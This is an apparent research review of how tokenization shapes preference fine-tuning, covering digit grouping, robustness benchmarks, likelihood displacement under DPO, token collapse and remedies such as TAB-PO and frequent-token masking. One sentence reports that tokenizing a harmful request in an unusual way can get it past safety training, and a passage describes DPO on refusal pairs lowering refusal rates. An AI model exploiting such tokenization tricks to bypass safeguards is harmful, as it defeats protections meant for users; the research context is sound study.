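Adding one to 299 changes all three digits, while adding one to 300 changes only the last. With one token per digit, 300 therefore starts with the same token as 399 but has no tokens in common with 299. If every number up to 999 has its own token, nothing in the tokens for 299 and 300 shows that the numbers are close, so the model has to learn this from its training data.

For longer numbers, the direction of grouping also affects which numbers share tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 2999 becomes "299" and "9" and shares a token with 299. Grouping from the right would split it into "2" and "999", so it would share a token with 999 instead.

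To see how this could affect preference fine-tuning, suppose a policy outputs each number from 000 to 999 with equal probability, and a person prefers 300 to 299. The table shows the effect of one unit step along the gradient of the DPO margin when the policy stores a separate score for every choice.

| Probability after one step | At the start | One token per digit | One token per number |
|---|---|---|---|
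| Exactly 300 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Anything from 300 to 399 | 10% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| Anything from 200 to 299 | 10% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

With one token per digit, the two numbers differ at the first token, so the comparison favours all numbers in the 300s over all numbers in the 200s. The probability of 399 doubles and that of 298 falls by 86%, although 298 is much closer to the number the person preferred. If the person had preferred 301 to 300, the shared tokens "3" and "0" would have cancelled, and only the probabilities for the last digit would have changed.

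A real network shares weights between these choices, which would make the pattern less clear. Still, anyone collecting preferences over prices, doses or distances might check whether many pairs have a round number between their two values. The same check applies to driving models that write positions as text, where 2.99 m and 3.00 m are only a centimetre apart.

### Digit grouping and arithmetic

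Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argued in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (September 2026) that number tokenization matters for arithmetic because of how a model writes numbers. Singh and Strouse had linked tokenization to arithmetic performance in leading models in 2024, but researchers mostly treated the link as a question of how a model reads numbers.

If a model writes 578 as one token, it has to predict all three digits in a single step, and the training loss penalizes 579 as much as 123. If it writes one digit at a time, each digit has its own loss, so the model can learn them separately, even though a random guess at the whole number is right one time in a thousand either way.

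To separate the effect of how a network reads numbers from how it writes them, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer networks to add three-digit numbers, independently varying whether the question and the answer used digits or whole numbers. They put the units first so that no digit depended on a later one. Networks that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably across ten random seeds, while those that wrote whole numbers did not. Changing the format of the question made little visible difference to the training curves.

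The best five checkpoints of each kind give a less tidy picture.

| Question in | Answer in | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

Only the networks that used whole numbers for both the question and the answer did clearly worse. The answer format seems to affect how reliably training succeeds more than what a successful run can achieve. The question format matters more than Baeumel and colleagues suggest.

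They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the network's internal features just before it began to write. In the networks that wrote digits, the classifiers could read only the first digit, and their accuracy on the other two was close to chance. In the networks that wrote whole numbers, the classifiers could read all three digits by the last layer.

This changed when the networks wrote the hundreds first, as people do. To write the 3 in 299 + 1 = 300, a network has to account for two carries from digits it hasn't written yet. The classifier's accuracy on the second digit rose from 12% to 69% in networks that read whole numbers and wrote digits, but only from 11% to 29% in those that used digits throughout. So a network can learn to look ahead when the current token requires it, but the loss at each position rewards only that position's token.

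Zheng and colleagues provide evidence that how input numbers are split into tokens affects arithmetic in a full-sized model. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The place value of each group therefore depends on the length of the number. When the researchers grouped the digits in the prompt from the right instead (8, 492, 079, 913), the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training. The model could already solve many of these problems, so much of the difficulty came from how the numbers were split.

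Neither result indicates how well a current model does arithmetic. A model that writes out intermediate results has less to work out for each token. But digit grouping can still distort comparisons between models. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 can put several digits in one token, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 give each digit its own token. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning this difference.

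### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

TokSuite isolates the tokenizer's effect in larger models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer. All had the same architecture, mix of training text in five languages, and number of training tokens. Their starting weights also matched, because tokens shared between vocabularies began with the same vector in each model.

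The researchers then altered easy multiple-choice questions in ways that change the tokens but keep the meaning, such as adding typos, dropping accents or using decorative Unicode letters. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

The average drop was 0.24. TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens learned from English alone, had the smallest drop, 0.17, and the other 13 tokenizers ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. Most of that range could be chance, since retraining the Llama 3.2 version from different random starting weights gave 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. TokenMonster stands out, but its model also got fewer of the unaltered questions right (88% in English, compared with 98% for the Gemma 2 tokenizer).

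Some individual effects are much larger. Decorative letters caused an average drop of 0.53, but only 0.11 for XGLM, whose tokenizer converts them to plain letters first. But the conversion also prevents a model with this tokenizer from writing decorative letters.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training. Their results on size support this: models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The evidence on training is weaker. Their model with Qwen 3's tokenizer had a drop of 0.26, while the released Qwen3-8B base model had a drop of only 0.11. Those two models differ in many ways besides training, but the gap shows that the tokenizer alone doesn't determine a model's robustness.

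TokSuite's questions mainly test how models read altered text. They reveal little about which answers a tokenizer makes hard to produce.

### Tokenizer Myths

Comparing tokenizers also requires a fair measure. The common choice is bits per byte, which is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that this measure isn't neutral. An untrained model gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so its score is

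$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

An untrained model needs exactly 8 bits per byte if every byte is a token. With byte pair encoding and a vocabulary of about 39,000, it needs only about 3 bits per byte for the correct answers in MMLU, because the tokenizer already encodes which strings are common.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also reject the idea that a lower score means a better model. In one set of trained models with 85 tokenizers, bits per byte had correlations of only +0.02 to −0.30 with scores on four benchmarks. Those benchmark scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the researchers also found a structural reason. If $x$ is a multiple-choice question, the cost of the correct answer $c^*$ splits into two parts:

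$$-\log_2 p(c^* \mid x) = -\log_2 P(\text{any option} \mid x) \;-\; \log_2 P(c^* \mid \text{any option}, x)$$

They call these the format term and the decision term. A third term appears when an option can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model gives the listed options 10% of its probability in total, and the correct option gets 40% of that. The format term is 3.3 bits and the decision term is 1.3 bits, so the loss is 4.6 bits. If a different tokenizer raises the total to 40% without changing how it is split among the options, the loss falls to 2.6 bits, but the model chooses the same answers.

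Across 49 trained models, including TokSuite's, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the format term. This held for models from two collections, on four benchmarks in two answer formats. The result is less informative for option-letter answers, because every model was guessing at random, so the decision term could not vary much.

This weakens studies that rely on bits per byte but doesn't entirely invalidate them. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In all 31 languages, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between random seeds, and it varied most in languages with little training data. Part of that variation could come from the tokenizer's head start. But the accuracy of grammatical judgements also varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in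 21 of the 24 languages tested, so the head start probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

If a tokenizer mainly affects whether a model gives an answer in the expected form, a few demonstrations of that form might remove much of the difference, which would be encouraging for preference fine-tuning. This is an inference, because Schaeffer and Koyejo tested only pretrained models.

### A leading space can change the answer

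Developers can also enforce the form of an answer when the model runs. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a set of rules, so a model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 can output only one of those numbers. This removes the format term, but the tokenizer still influences the decision.

Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. The model answered 3 when restricted to plain digits and 5 when restricted to digits with a leading space. The two sets look the same to a reader, but the model scores "5" and " 5" as separate tokens.

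They then ran about 1.3 million classifications with eight models from four families. Allowing a leading space improved agreement with human labels for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models but made little difference for Phi models. Starting the answer on a new line had a similar benefit for the same three families, and allowing the leading space then made little difference.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the models learned the tokens with spaces better. In a large public collection of text, these tokens were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as their counterparts without spaces for the three model families that benefited, but only 1.7 times as common for Phi. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the two versions of a token had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.02 for random pairs and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

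But a factor of 2.5 seems small when both tokens are common, and context may explain more. If a model gives most of the probability to a space or a new line before its answer, plain digits are all improbable at that point. Constrained decoding then picks the most probable digit, even though all the probabilities are tiny and training did little to make them accurate. This would also explain why a new line makes the space unnecessary.

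Under-trained tokens, which Land and Bartolo studied in 2024, are a more extreme case. They can arise when developers reuse another model's tokenizer, as Meta did when it used GPT-2's for its OPT models. For example, if the tokenizer's training text often contained the typo "teh", the vocabulary might include a token for it that almost never appears in the model's training text.

The gradients show why preference fine-tuning is unlikely to repair them. If a token never appears in the data, supervised training only pushes its score down, and the push fades as the token's probability approaches zero. In DPO, a token that appears in neither answer gets no direct push at the point where the answers first differ, because its terms cancel. A preferred answer would have to contain the token, and few people would write one that did. (Preference training can even narrow the range of tokens a model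 uses, an effect called vocabulary collapse, which the next section covers.)

### Does fine-tuning remove these effects?

Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to unusual ways of splitting text into tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models prompts split into single characters. The base models replied with near-gibberish, in which at most 32% of words were common English ones. Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Across 20 benchmarks with randomly split prompts, instruction-tuned models kept between 73% (OLMo 2 7B) and 93% (Qwen2.5 7B) of their normal performance.

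But tuning may have changed how the models respond more than how they process the input. Zheng and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked which one contained the mistake. The base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned model 56%, where guessing gives 50%. They argue that both models treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes, but the base model imitates the mistakes while the tuned one has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. In a smaller model, this ability almost disappeared when they removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

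*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the benefit also varies widely between languages, models and tasks. Safety training may depend on the usual tokenization too, since Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that tokenizing a harmful request in an unusual way can get it past that training.

Fine-tuning on normally tokenized text can leave a model fragile when the same text is split into tokens differently. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, and random tokenization then reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. When they split tokens at random during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it didn't fall on normal text. *StochasTok* (2025) used the same kind of splitting to improve existing models' understanding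 of the parts of words. In these cases, new training data solved the problem without replacing the original tokenizer, so the tokenizer was not the obstacle.

TokSuite's tests of released models allow a rough comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions. The figures are average relative drops, so lower is better.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.15 |
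| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Two models improved, one got slightly worse and one stayed the same, so ordinary post-training doesn't reliably remove this kind of fragility.

None of these experiments applied the same preference training to matched models with different tokenizers, and such tests appear to be scarce. Altıntaş and colleagues leave instruction-following to future work, and Baeumel and colleagues exclude preference optimization from their claims. The pretraining studies show that a tokenizer can affect how reliably a model learns arithmetic and how well it handles altered text. They don't show whether the same preference pairs would correct one model but not another. TokSuite's 14 models are public, so researchers could tune them all on the same pairs, including pairs of numbers on either side of 300, and compare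 what changes.

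## Where does probability go when two answers share most of their tokens?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so both answers can become less likely while the loss falls. The probability they lose goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It does little harm if the probability goes to a rewording of the preferred answer, but it can also go to an answer with the opposite meaning.

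### When "No" beats "Never"

Suppose a model can answer No, Never or Yes when asked whether it agrees with a statement. Each token's score is a fixed value plus a weight times one internal number $h$, which starts at zero. The weights are 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes, so a higher $h$ means more disagreement.

A person prefers No to Never, perhaps because Never sounds too strong. The DPO margin is a constant minus $h$, so each unit step along its gradient lowers $h$ by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training goes like this:

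| Steps | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.04% | 96.2% | 0.55 |

No goes from 5 times as likely as Never to 107 times as likely, as intended, but the model now answers Yes. The shared number causes this problem, because if each token had its own score, one step would have raised No to 95%. A comparison that preferred No to Yes would have pushed $h$ in the opposite direction, twice as strongly.

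A real network has thousands of such numbers, but a similar rule holds. If $w_z$ is the output layer's weight vector for token $z$, and $w_+$ and $w_-$ are those of the preferred and rejected tokens, then for any third token

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z) \;=\; c\; w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-) \;+\; \text{a term that is the same for every such } z$$

where $c$ is positive. Whatever No and Never have in common cancels in $w_+ - w_-$. What remains may point away from Never more than it points towards No, and Yes may lie in that direction.

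Razin and colleagues tested this on small models they had fine-tuned to give the preferred one-token answer. They then ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. The table shows how far, on average, the preferred token's probability had fallen at its lowest point.

| Model | Comparison | Preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | no, yes, Yeah |
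| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes, and Yes with a leading space |

The largest fall, in the last row, is harmless because most readers wouldn't notice a lower-case letter or an extra space. The preferred token's own probability is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

### Similar wording or similar meaning?

For longer answers, the similarity that matters is in the network's internal features. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the final hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derived a score they call CHES:

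$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The derivation is approximate because it treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one directly, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which turned out to be mostly positive, with ones. The resulting score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score, trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and measured the change in the preferred answers' log probability. Log probability fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

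Sorting the same pairs by edit distance, a measure of how much their text differs, barely predicted displacement. Shared tokens are therefore not enough to cause displacement, at least in ordinary chat data. Two answers with little wording in common can still risk it if the network represents them similarly.

For example, training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model was already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

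Prefix cancellation may contribute to a drop in the probability of the words two answers share at the start. If both answers are refusals that open with "I can't", the terms for those words cancel in the loss. No direct term then supports them, and updates meant for the later wording can lower their probability unopposed.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Filtering stopped working when it kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so most of the comparisons in this dataset were harmful.

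### Squeezing

Ren and Sutherland (2025) gave a different account. According to the summary in *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), lowering the probability of rejected tokens "squeezes" probability towards tokens the base model already favoured.

With a softmax, lowering one token's log probability by gradient descent raises the score of each other token in proportion to how probable that other token already is. Suppose Yes starts at 80%, No at 15% and Never at 5%, each with a separate score, and a unit step pushes Never down. The score of Yes rises by 0.80 and that of No by only 0.15. Yes ends at 90.2%, while No falls to 8.8% even though it wasn't the rejected token.

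At the first token where two answers differ, DPO's upward push on the preferred token exactly offsets the squeezing caused by its downward push on the rejected token, because both pushes act on the same set of scores. Later tokens follow different text, so the offset is no longer exact. Squeezing should therefore matter most in the later part of a rejected answer.

The two accounts predict that different tokens will gain probability. Under squeezing, probability moves to whatever the model was already likely to write. Under the rule from Razin and colleagues, it moves to tokens whose weight vectors point in the direction from the rejected token towards the preferred one, however unlikely those tokens were at first. Both effects can occur at once. Neither account gives a reason to expect a chatbot to repeat a meaningless fragment that it had almost never written before.

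### One token takes over

Li and colleagues reported such a case in October 2026. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the model gave its highest score to the best response 99.5% of the time. But when asked to write a response, it repeated the token "textt", which had absorbed 89% of the probability that other tokens lost during training.

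Their explanation starts with the final hidden vector $h_t$, which the output layer turns into scores at position $t$. They split its change since the start of training into two parts:

$$h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

The common offset $\bar b$ is the average change over all positions and many answers, and $r_t$ is the remaining change at position $t$. Adding $\bar b$ at every position affects the preferred and rejected answers about equally, so a loss that depends on their difference hardly changes. In four collapsed models, the offset lowered the average log probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of answer, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

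The offset also adds a fixed amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens in neither answer. Suppose the base model's top token scores 20 points higher than "textt". If the model always picks the top token, an offset that raises "textt" by 12 points relative to that token doesn't change the output, but one that raises it by 24 puts "textt" first. Since the offset is the same at every position, this can happen almost everywhere at once. The tokens that moved into first place typically started 17 to 39 points behind, so the base model gave them less than one 20-millionth of the probability of its top token.

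Four experiments support this explanation:

- **Adding one part at a time.** With $\bar b$ alone added to the base model's hidden vectors, the winning token ranked first at nearly every position of the rejected answers. With $r_t$ alone, it rarely did.
- **Hiding the offset from the loss.** When the researchers subtracted $\bar b$ before scoring the rejected answers in training, no token took over in Llama-2.
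- **Transplanting it.** Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model made the token dominate the output on every test prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. If the researchers removed only the part of $\bar b$ that favoured this token, a different token took over.
- **Removing it afterwards.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's scores reduced the share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%.

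The transplant is the most convincing, because the offset caused the collapse without any of the other changes that training had made.

### How often does this happen?

Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed on the driving lists. Twelve settled on a single token, while most outputs of the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three that didn't collapse, two had at most half as much training as some of the models that did.

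However, these runs used a ranking loss that averages log probabilities per token and has no reference model. Ordinary DPO did much better when the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on general preference pairs. "Push stops at" is the gap per token, in natural logarithms, beyond which the loss has almost no gradient. "Dose" is the offset's advantage for the leading candidate token divided by the lead it must overcome, so a token can take over only when the dose is above 1.

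| Loss | Passes over the data | Push stops at | Dose | Degenerate outputs | Preferred to the base model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 3 | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 9 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that also averages log-probabilities over tokens and does not use a reference model. The last column shows the evaluation from a public reward model.

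DPO is protected by summing its score over the whole answer rather than by its reference model, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and answers of 182 tokens, DPO's gradient is almost gone once the gap reaches about $5/(0.1 \times 182)$, or 0.3 per token. With $\beta$ at 0.12, the per-token loss keeps widening the gap until it reaches $5/0.12$, or 42. A smaller $\beta$ or much shorter answers would raise DPO's limit, which is worth checking for formats such as option letters or manoeuvre tokens.

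SimPO's samples were poor even when no single token dominated. They turned into strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition doesn't detect. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model helped for a while. When SimPO used the settings its developers recommend, the judge preferred its output 63% of the time after three passes but only 34% after nine.

Across 17 Llama-2 runs, accuracy at ranking held-out answers had a correlation of −0.78 with how often the reward model preferred the run's output. Picking a checkpoint by ranking accuracy may therefore select one with some of the worst outputs.

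### Records that differ in a few fields

Structured outputs are an extreme case of answers that share most of their tokens. Many software systems use models to produce JSON, a text format in which braces, quotation marks and field names surround the values. A correct record and a wrong one may differ only in a label.

Fodeh and colleagues deliberately built such pairs. The preferred answer was a correct record, and they made the rejected answer by replacing a label with one the model often confused with the correct one, deleting an entry, or adding a false entry. They describe two problems with using DPO on these pairs. Much of the update may go to punctuation and field names, which they call gradient dilution. Because DPO's loss depends only on the total gap between the two answers, a correct label can also become less likely as long as other tokens make up for it.

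Fodeh and colleagues' token counts probably overstate the dilution. Punctuation and field names make up most of each record, but the push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and a fine-tuned model gives tokens like braces a very high probability. If a record has 80 such tokens at 99% and 20 decisive ones at 80%, the pushes add up to 0.8 and 4.0, so the first group gets 17% of the total push despite being 80% of the tokens. But Fodeh and colleagues also measured the gradients directly, and they report that a substantial part of an update from DPO or its variants can still go to tokens that don't affect correctness.

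Their remedy, TAB-PO, adds a supervised term to the preference loss for each token of the preferred answer whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \text{ over tokens with } \pi_\theta < \tau$$

This "barrier" supports correct tokens the model is unsure of, including those in a shared beginning, which DPO leaves out. Optional weights can make labels and quoted text count more than punctuation.

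An early version with such weights labelled messages between patients and clinicians. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed labels against false ones, for the most fine-grained labels.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.1 | 83.2 |

TAB-PO also beat DPO and four of its variants. The average standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 points to 1.7. The largest model's score for quoting the supporting text fell slightly, from 88.6 to 87.9, but this drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

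Performance depends heavily on the barrier. In a later set of tests, lowering $\tau$ from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the barrier covers only very unlikely tokens, cut the score for the finest labels from 78.1 to 48.6. Training at that setting is close to ordinary DPO on nearly identical records, which evidently does serious damage. Keeping $\tau$ at 0.87 but cutting $\lambda$ to a fifth lowered the score by only about one point, so the number of tokens the barrier covers matters more than its strength.

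Pairs were also less useful when the two records differed very little. Training with rejected records that differed from the preferred one in about 16% of tokens raised the average score by 1.2 points, but using those that differed in about 8% raised it by only 0.2.

### Leaving out the commonest tokens

Saini, Tang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for ordinary text in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2026). They counted the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and excluded from the DPO score every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. This removed about 50 types, such as "the", commas, line breaks and the asterisks that mark bold text. The model still reads and writes these tokens, but their probabilities no longer count directly towards the gap.

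In one dataset of human preferences, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two answers in a pair. These frequent tokens carry little information about which answer is better. A reward model given only these tokens matched the human choice 51.7% of the time, close to chance. It did so 61.4% of the time when given only the other tokens, and 67.8% when given the full answers.

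Masking raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 50.4% under DPO to 53.1%. On the harder Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 34.9% to 36.5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by similar amounts, from 49.7% to 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 52.1% to 53.4% on Arena-Hard.

The result depended heavily on how many token types were masked. With the roughly 25 most frequent types masked, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 48.2%, and with about 100 it was 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If frequent tokens mostly add noise, masking 25 types should have captured some of the benefit of masking 50. Saini and colleagues don't explain why it lowered the win rate instead, and the gain at 50 may partly depend on the choice of threshold. Masking 50 random types made almost no difference, but this is a weak control because random types cover far fewer words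 in the text than frequent ones.

### Steadier training or new behaviour?

None of these remedies adds a symbol to the vocabulary or changes how the decoder reads the symbols, so the set of possible outputs stays the same. Most limit damage. When Li and colleagues subtracted the offset from their collapsed model, it wrote normal text again but still didn't use the answer format in the training lists, because it had never learned to.

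TAB-PO's barrier works like a demonstration, so it can raise the probability of a correct label that the model almost never writes, even where the preference term gives no direct help. In practice this can make a behaviour achievable, but the change comes from the supervised signal.

A comparison by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their remedy hides the offset from the loss, penalises its size or its effect on the vocabulary, and adds a supervised term for the preferred answer. When Llama-2 was trained this way on general preference data in lists of four answers, its output scored higher than the base model's on the reward model 65% of the time. The figure was 64% with the supervised term alone and 17% with offset control alone. The untreated run reached 25%, but it trained on pairs, and a second reward model gave 15% for offset control alone and 6% for the untreated run.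 It is therefore unclear whether offset control alone does harm, but it clearly isn't enough to produce good answers.

On the driving lists, the supervised term alone left only 2% of outputs degenerate after nine passes, compared with 6–12% for the full remedy. But 71% of the displaced probability still went to one rare token. A supervised term can move the problem to positions after the end of the desired answer, which short tests don't cover. With twice as much training, the penalties failed in one model, OLMo-2, where the displaced probability moved to families of related words.

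Masking can make some corrections harder to learn. If people prefer plain paragraphs to bold text and lists, much of that preference is expressed in the asterisks and line breaks, which the mask removes from the score. In Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the token types above the threshold also include the digits 0 to 5. A comparison between "2 metres" and "3 metres" would then not directly raise or lower the probability of either digit, and any effect would have to come from the words that follow.

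## Does behaviour learned in one output format carry over to another?

Developers often train a model in one output format and use it in another. They may tune a chatbot on pairs of written answers and then let it call tools, or use option letters to test a behaviour that users will see in full sentences. When the new format expresses the same action with different tokens, the model may stop favouring that action even though its weights haven't changed.

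### Ceiling and mismatch

Mu and colleagues studied this problem in software agents. An agent works through a harness, which is the code that writes its prompts, lists its tools and carries out its outputs. The harness includes both the output format and input features such as the order of information in the prompt.

Their analysis extends the earlier split of the objective into $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the ideal policy. For a task with many decisions, it becomes

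$$J = C - M, \qquad M = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\Pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\Pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The return $J$ is the total reward minus the KL penalty, with each successive decision discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The ceiling $C$ is the best return any policy can reach under the harness. The mismatch $M$ is what the agent loses by departing from the ideal policy $\Pi^*$, averaged over the situations $s$ it encounters. The policies here are over semantic actions, which the chain rule for KL divergence allows when the reward depends only on the action.

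Suppose an agent chooses between a correct button with a reward of 1 and a wrong button with a reward of 0. Its reference model picks each half the time, and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. The highest possible return after the KL penalty, or ceiling, is 0.93, because even the ideal policy incurs some penalty. An agent that presses the correct button 90% of the time has a return of 0.86, so its mismatch, the gap between its return and the ceiling, is 0.07. More training can reduce the mismatch without changing the ceiling.

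A new harness can change both which actions are available and how often the reference model chooses them. If it keeps the same buttons but makes the reference model press the right one only 1% of the time, the ceiling falls to 0.54. A low ceiling can therefore mean either that the format lacks a useful action or only that the reference model rarely chooses it.

### New codes for the same actions

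The main experiments used three kinds of simulated web task. In two of them, the agent ticks the checkboxes that match a list of words or their synonyms. In the third, it clicks five numbered tiles in ascending order, but the remaining numbers disappear after the first click. At each step the model answers with the one-letter code of an action listed in the prompt.

Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on a reward of 1 for completing a task exactly and 0 otherwise. The tasks were small enough to map every situation the agent could reach, so they could compute the policy gradient exactly, over all situations and actions, instead of estimating it from samples. This rules out a common cause of failure, in which training misses an action because it was never sampled.

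They then froze the weights and reassigned the letters, updating both the decoder and the list in the prompt. The results are for 576 new tasks.

| Letters | Situations in which the model's top choice changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | – | 85.0% |
| Shifted by one place | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| In a random order | 25.3% | 67.6% |
| In reverse order | 30.0% | 68.2% |

Changing which letter stood for which action did not change the best decision in any situation or the highest achievable score. A model that found the right action in the list and copied its letter would have scored as well as before. This model's score fell, so it had evidently learned, in part, to write certain letters in certain situations regardless of which actions they stood for.

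Reassigning the letters changes the prompt as well as the output, so the test doesn't isolate the output format. Reversing the order of the prompt's main fields while keeping the letters the same had a larger effect, reducing success to 19.2%. Rewriting the menu of actions as a list had almost no effect (86.0%). Trained behaviour can therefore become tied to many features of a harness besides the output codes.

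DPO might have the same weakness, although the study used task rewards rather than preference pairs. If a person prefers the action with code B to the one with code D, learning to write B regardless of which action it stands for lowers the loss just as much as learning to choose the preferred action. A larger model might read the list of codes more reliably than this small one did.

### A new format that looks worse at first

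In another experiment, the new harness added outputs that let the agent choose two clicks in a single decision, which raised the ceiling slightly. Mu and colleagues moved the trained model to this harness, then trained one copy further under each harness for the same number of updates. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Single clicks | Pairs of clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|
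| Original | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| After more training with single clicks | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| After training with pairs allowed | 78.3 | 88.2 |

Without further training, switching to the new harness lowered the return, because the mismatch rose by 0.123 while the ceiling rose by only 0.012. Training under the new harness then cut the mismatch from 0.137 to 0.019, which brought the return slightly above the original model's, by 0.008 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.014). That interval covers variation between test tasks but not between training runs. However, the adapted model completed fewer tasks with single clicks than before.

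When moving a model to a new harness lowers its return, further training can make up the loss only if the new ceiling, the highest return possible in that harness, is above the model's original return. Of the 30 possible moves among six harnesses, 22 lowered the frozen model's return. In 13 of these, the new ceiling was too low for any amount of training to make up the loss. The researchers trained models for the other nine moves. Return ended above its original level in all seven moves that raised the ceiling, but in neither of the two that lowered it.

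One harness raised the ceiling by 0.081 without using a richer format. It kept the original single clicks and only added instructions to the prompt, which made the reference model more likely to choose well. Adding pairs of clicks raised the ceiling much less.

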